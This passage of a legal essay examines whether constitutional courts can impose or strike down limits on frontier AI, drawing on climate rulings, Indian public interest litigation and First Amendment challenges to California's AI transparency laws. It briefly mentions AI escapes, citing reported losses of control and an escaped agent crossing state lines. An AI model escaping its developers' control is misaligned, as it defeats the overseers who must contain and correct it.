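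The AI Act could give the same right to established safety and consumer groups, and the nurse could use it by joining 3,999 other people. The Commission can take 16 weeks or more to reply under the environmental rules, so the AI Act would need a shorter deadline, perhaps 10 working days for a claim that a required evaluation is missing. A court would still respect the Commission's choice of priorities, but the Commission would have to say in writing whether Tarn did the evaluation and, if not, why the model was still on sale.

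## Can constitutional courts create or strike down limits on AI?

The nurses in Fresno and Lyon have been trying to enforce limits that a legislature has enacted. Where no such limit exists, a claimant has to argue that a constitution or a human rights treaty obliges the state to protect her. That requires **constitutional review**, a court's examination of whether a law, or a failure to make one, breaches the constitution. Developers can also ask for this review to have a limit struck down.

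### Courts that made governments act on climate change

Climate cases are the closest precedents for a claim that the state must limit AI, because climate change also threatens nearly everyone and will do much of its harm in the future.

| Case | Who could sue | Right | What the court required | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* (Netherlands, 2019) | A foundation acting in the general interest | Life, and private and family life | Emissions at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020 | Cut coal power, and roughly met the target with help from the pandemic |
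| German climate order (2021) | Individuals, many of them young, but not environmental groups | Personal freedom, which steep cuts after 2030 would restrict | A plan for cuts after 2030, by the end of 2022 | Moved its date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, then loosened its yearly targets in 2024 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) | An association of over 2,000 older women, but not four members who sued individually | Private and family life, and access to a court | Closing the gaps in Swiss climate law, by means that Switzerland chose | Said it was already doing enough, after both houses of parliament had criticised the ruling |
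| *Held v. Montana* (2024) | Sixteen children and young people | A "clean and healthful environment" | An end to a ban on considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews | Required emissions estimates for some fossil fuel projects, but stopped officials from refusing permits because of a review |

These courts avoided, in different ways, the problem that defeated the families in *Carvalho*. The German judges held that a law can affect a person individually even if it also affects a very large number of other people. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, was stricter with individuals. It required them to show intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for protection, but it let an association sue without proving that any member met that test. The nurse in Lyon would probably also do better suing through an association.

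In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people claimed a constitutional right to a climate that could sustain human life. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of them had suffered concrete injuries and that federal policy had contributed to them. It still ruled 2–1 that they lacked standing, because no judge had the power to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2025. So the nurse in Fresno could prove her injury and still lose if she asked a court to order a national AI policy.

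The two clearest successes came from orders with a number or a date. In *Urgenda*, anyone could check whether emissions had fallen by 25%. The Swiss ruling left the government more discretion, and the government then argued that it had already complied. In March 2025, the governments supervising the judgment asked it for more evidence. *Held* removed a ban, but the legislature could limit the ruling's effect by rewriting the review process.

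### Suing on behalf of strangers in India

India has gone furthest in letting uninjured people sue. Since the early 1980s, its Supreme Court has let any member of the public acting in good faith bring a case for people too poor or vulnerable to bring their own. It has accepted letters as petitions. A citizen can also sue over a breach of public duty that injures the general public, which would help the nurse.

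India's Supreme Court has sometimes made rules itself where legislation was lacking. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), women's groups sued after the gang rape of a social worker. India had no statute on sexual harassment at work, so the judges issued rules for employers, which applied until Parliament passed an act in 2013.

This openness has drawbacks. The Court has a backlog of more than 80,000 cases, and in 2010 it told judges to check petitioners' motives and penalise frivolous suits. Its orders may also affect people who were not in court. In 1996 the Court ordered 168 polluting factories to leave Delhi or close, and critics say it hardly heard the workers.

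A court can also misjudge how people will respond to its rules. In December 2016 the Indian Supreme Court banned alcohol sales within 500 metres of major highways to reduce drunk driving. Some states then reclassified highways as local roads, and the Court soon relaxed the ban. If judges banned training runs above a certain size, developers could split a run into smaller ones, and the judges could not respond until another case came before them.

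Petitioners have used this procedure for AI. In 2023 a lawyer asked the Delhi High Court to order the government to regulate AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings), and the court later told the government to appoint a committee. The case concerned the copying of people's faces and voices, not the danger of frontier models.

### Would the climate cases help an AI claimant?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a constitutional or human rights claim for limits on frontier AI. The closest case is the four nonprofits' suit in San Francisco, but it relies on an ordinary statute. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the four, as saying that the suit asks the court to "apply existing law".

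A constitutional claim would need better evidence than an AI claimant has now. Climate claimants could rely on reports whose summaries governments had approved line by line. Independent experts wrote the International AI Safety Report, with the backing of about 30 countries. It would help a claimant show that serious scientists worry about biological weapons and losing control of AI. But it also records disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes are, so a government could cite it in its defence.

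Contributions to AI risk are also harder to measure than contributions to climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a judge can add up a country's share. An AI claimant in 2026 could count computing operations, test scores and escapes, including the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, but could not convert any of these into a quantity of danger. A model trained with 10^26 operations may be less dangerous than a smaller one with poor safeguards.

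Her most serious problem is that governments haven't agreed on a target. In *Urgenda*, the judges took the figure of 25% from the bottom of a range, 25% to 40%, that the Netherlands had accepted in international climate talks as necessary for developed countries. For AI there are mostly proposals. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article by Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, reports that a British MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. A bill shows what some legislators want but doesn't commit the state to anything.

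In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage that a single oil company had to achieve. A judge might similarly accept that Tarn has to make its models safer but have no basis for deciding how safe they must be.

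An older human rights case seems more useful. In 1991 experts warned Turkish authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Nobody installed ventilation, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people in the slum below. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life obliges a state to regulate dangerous activities and inform people about the risks. The court didn't need a global target for methane because the authorities had ignored a specific warning about that site.

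If Tarn operated in Europe, a claimant could combine that case with *KlimaSeniorinnen*. If the EU's scientific panel warned that Tarn's model could help someone make a pathogen, and the government had no procedure for responding, an association could ask for an order requiring the government to create one. But the Istanbul victims won only after the explosion, and the Court has never applied the ruling to software.

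The US Constitution offers much less. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had left a boy with his violent father, who beat him so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't require the state to protect people from private violence. Montana's constitutional right to a healthy environment might help somebody who lives next to a data centre, but applying it to what the data centre's models can do would be a stretch.

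### When a developer says that a limit violates free speech

Developers can get into court more easily. A law that requires Tarn to publish something applies to Tarn by name or by size, so Tarn can sue before anyone has fined it. Tarn would mainly argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that judges apply to laws requiring disclosure.

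| Test | What the state must show | A law that faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Reports on how social media companies define hate speech (blocked) |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Summaries of AI training data (still in force) |
| Lenient review (*Zauderer*) | It requires facts that are uncontroversial, and isn't unduly burdensome | Notices about mobile phone radiation (upheld) |

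The hate speech case began when X, formerly Twitter, challenged a 2022 California law. The law made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined six kinds of content, including racism and disinformation. A company that left out required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for a unanimous appeals panel that these reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law.

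The panel suggested that the state could instead ask a company whether it moderated certain categories of content, without requiring it to define them. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judges admitted this might be unconstitutional too. Legislatures therefore can't be sure what they may require.

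xAI is now testing the same arguments on AI. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, it argues that the law compels speech, discriminates against its viewpoint, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague.

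In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help customers compare products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data. He therefore applied the intermediate test. But he also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). More evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to customers or ask for too much.

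An appeals panel heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

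Some free speech advocates support California's side. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* describes a brief asking the judges to give governments substantial leeway over accurate information about products. This support deserves some weight because the institute exists to defend free speech and has no obvious reason to favour a regulator.

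SB 53 could be harder to defend than the training-data law because a developer that publishes thresholds for catastrophic risk is giving an opinion, not reporting a fact such as whether a dataset includes personal information. Sokhansanj and Arnold recall that in 2024 the same appeals court blocked a law that made online businesses "opine on and mitigate" risks to children. California would answer that those businesses had to judge other people's speech, while Tarn has to assess a danger in its own product. That difference seems real, but no court has ruled on it.

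An order to run a biological weapons test regulates what Tarn does, so the free speech objection to it is weak. But under SB 53, the duty to test comes from the framework that Tarn has to publish. If a court struck down the duty to publish, Tarn could withdraw the framework, and the attorney general would have no promise left to enforce. A legislature can reduce this risk by putting the test itself in the statute and asking only for a sworn statement of facts about the product, like the one in the model clause for citizen suits.

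### Is a licence to release a model a form of censorship?

A licensing system goes further than disclosure because the developer has to wait for permission. If releasing a model counts as speech, the licensing requirement is a **prior restraint**, a government measure that stops speech in advance. American courts presume that such measures are unlawful.

Courts haven't settled whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the code engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss it. They think the amendment probably doesn't protect the weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read as an argument. Developers could reply that a language model's weights exist to produce language. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

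The main precedent on software doesn't settle the matter. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the government couldn't require Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Later courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, even when they accepted that code can be expressive.

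Even if a model is speech, a licence can be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled for him because the procedure put the burden on him and didn't guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. Drawing on this line of cases, Mark and Scher say an AI licence would need clear standards, quick decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government.

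The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet some of these conditions, including the burden of proof, but 45 days with hardly any access to a judge looks a lot like Maryland's mistake. The superintelligence ban is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because its pause on development has no fixed end.

The government's best argument is that it is regulating a dangerous capability, whatever text the model produces. Courts require fewer safeguards when a rule doesn't depend on the content of speech. That argument is harder to make for a biological weapons test, which checks whether the model will write particular instructions. If a court rejected the argument, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, but it might succeed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups legal training, even for peaceful purposes, without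 requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Courts would probably uphold a narrow licensing requirement for models with weapons-related abilities on the same reasoning, but probably not one that covered every large model and set no deadline for deciding applications.

### Can California regulate a model trained in Texas?

The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

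*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made this argument harder for developers. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, and nearly all its pork comes from other states. Farmers in Iowa and elsewhere complained that the ban forced them to rebuild their barns. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because it changes what people do in other states. It upheld the ban 5–4, but most justices thought that an excessive burden could still make a neutral law invalid.

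SB 53 treats developers in San Francisco and Austin alike, so Tarn couldn't easily claim discrimination. A rule requiring a model to pass a test before Californians can use it would resemble the pork ban. Tarn would have a better case if California tried to halt a training run in Texas for a model that nobody had offered to Californians. California could reply that an escaped agent might reach its residents anyway, and the Court didn't say in *Ross* how to treat a danger that crosses the border without a sale.

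Tarn's case would be strongest if state rules conflicted. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on lorries. Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers travelling between the two states had to change them. If one state made Tarn publish its test results and another forbade publication because of the biological risk, Tarn could make the same complaint.

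Congress may authorise state rules that would otherwise burden interstate trade too much, but it must do so very clearly. If the final FRONTIER Act expressly let states go further than federal law, developers would lose much of their commerce clause argument but keep their free speech argument.

### Should judges be making AI policy?

A judge who orders a government to limit AI has to weigh a possible catastrophe against medical research, jobs and military competition, usually after hearing from only a few parties. Voters can't dismiss the judge, and ordinary legislation can't reverse a constitutional ruling. These objections are especially strong in the Swiss climate case. Swiss voters narrowly rejected a stricter climate law in a June 2021 referendum, and less than three years later the European Court of Human Rights held that Swiss climate law was too weak.

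The European Court of Human Rights answered that democracy is more than the will of the majority. Switzerland had chosen to join the human rights convention, just as the people of Montana had approved a constitution with a right to a healthy environment in 1972. On this view, judges are enforcing promises that elected bodies made, and a right gives little protection if a majority can ignore it. Elections also do little for children, who can't vote and will live longest with the consequences.

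That reply covers only what a constitution promises. Montana's mentions the environment, but no constitution sets an acceptable level of risk from AI, and a judge who derived one from the right to life would be making the choice herself. The German order also depended on the fact that only so much carbon can safely enter the atmosphere, so generous limits today meant harsh ones later. Someone could argue that careless AI development today will lead to intrusive surveillance later, but there is no fixed budget from which a court could calculate that effect.

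The democratic objection applies equally to xAI's suit. If a court strikes down AB 2013 or SB 53, unelected judges will have overruled a legislature that did act. That may be more intrusive than *Urgenda*, which left the Dutch government free to choose how to cut emissions. People who want judges to stay out of AI policy should be uneasy about both kinds of ruling. They could still defend xAI's suit by arguing that the Constitution protects free speech and doesn't mention safety from AI, but the framers discussed nothing close to the "high-level summary" of training data that AB 2013 requires.

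Britain has a less drastic form of review. If a court finds that an act of Parliament violates human rights, it can issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the act in force and lets Parliament decide what to do. A claimant in an AI case could use a similar power to get a public ruling that the state had no procedure for handling a warning about a dangerous model, without asking a judge to write the procedure. A government could ignore the ruling, but it would have to do so openly. German judges were firmer but still left the policy to politicians, giving the legislature a deadline to decide.
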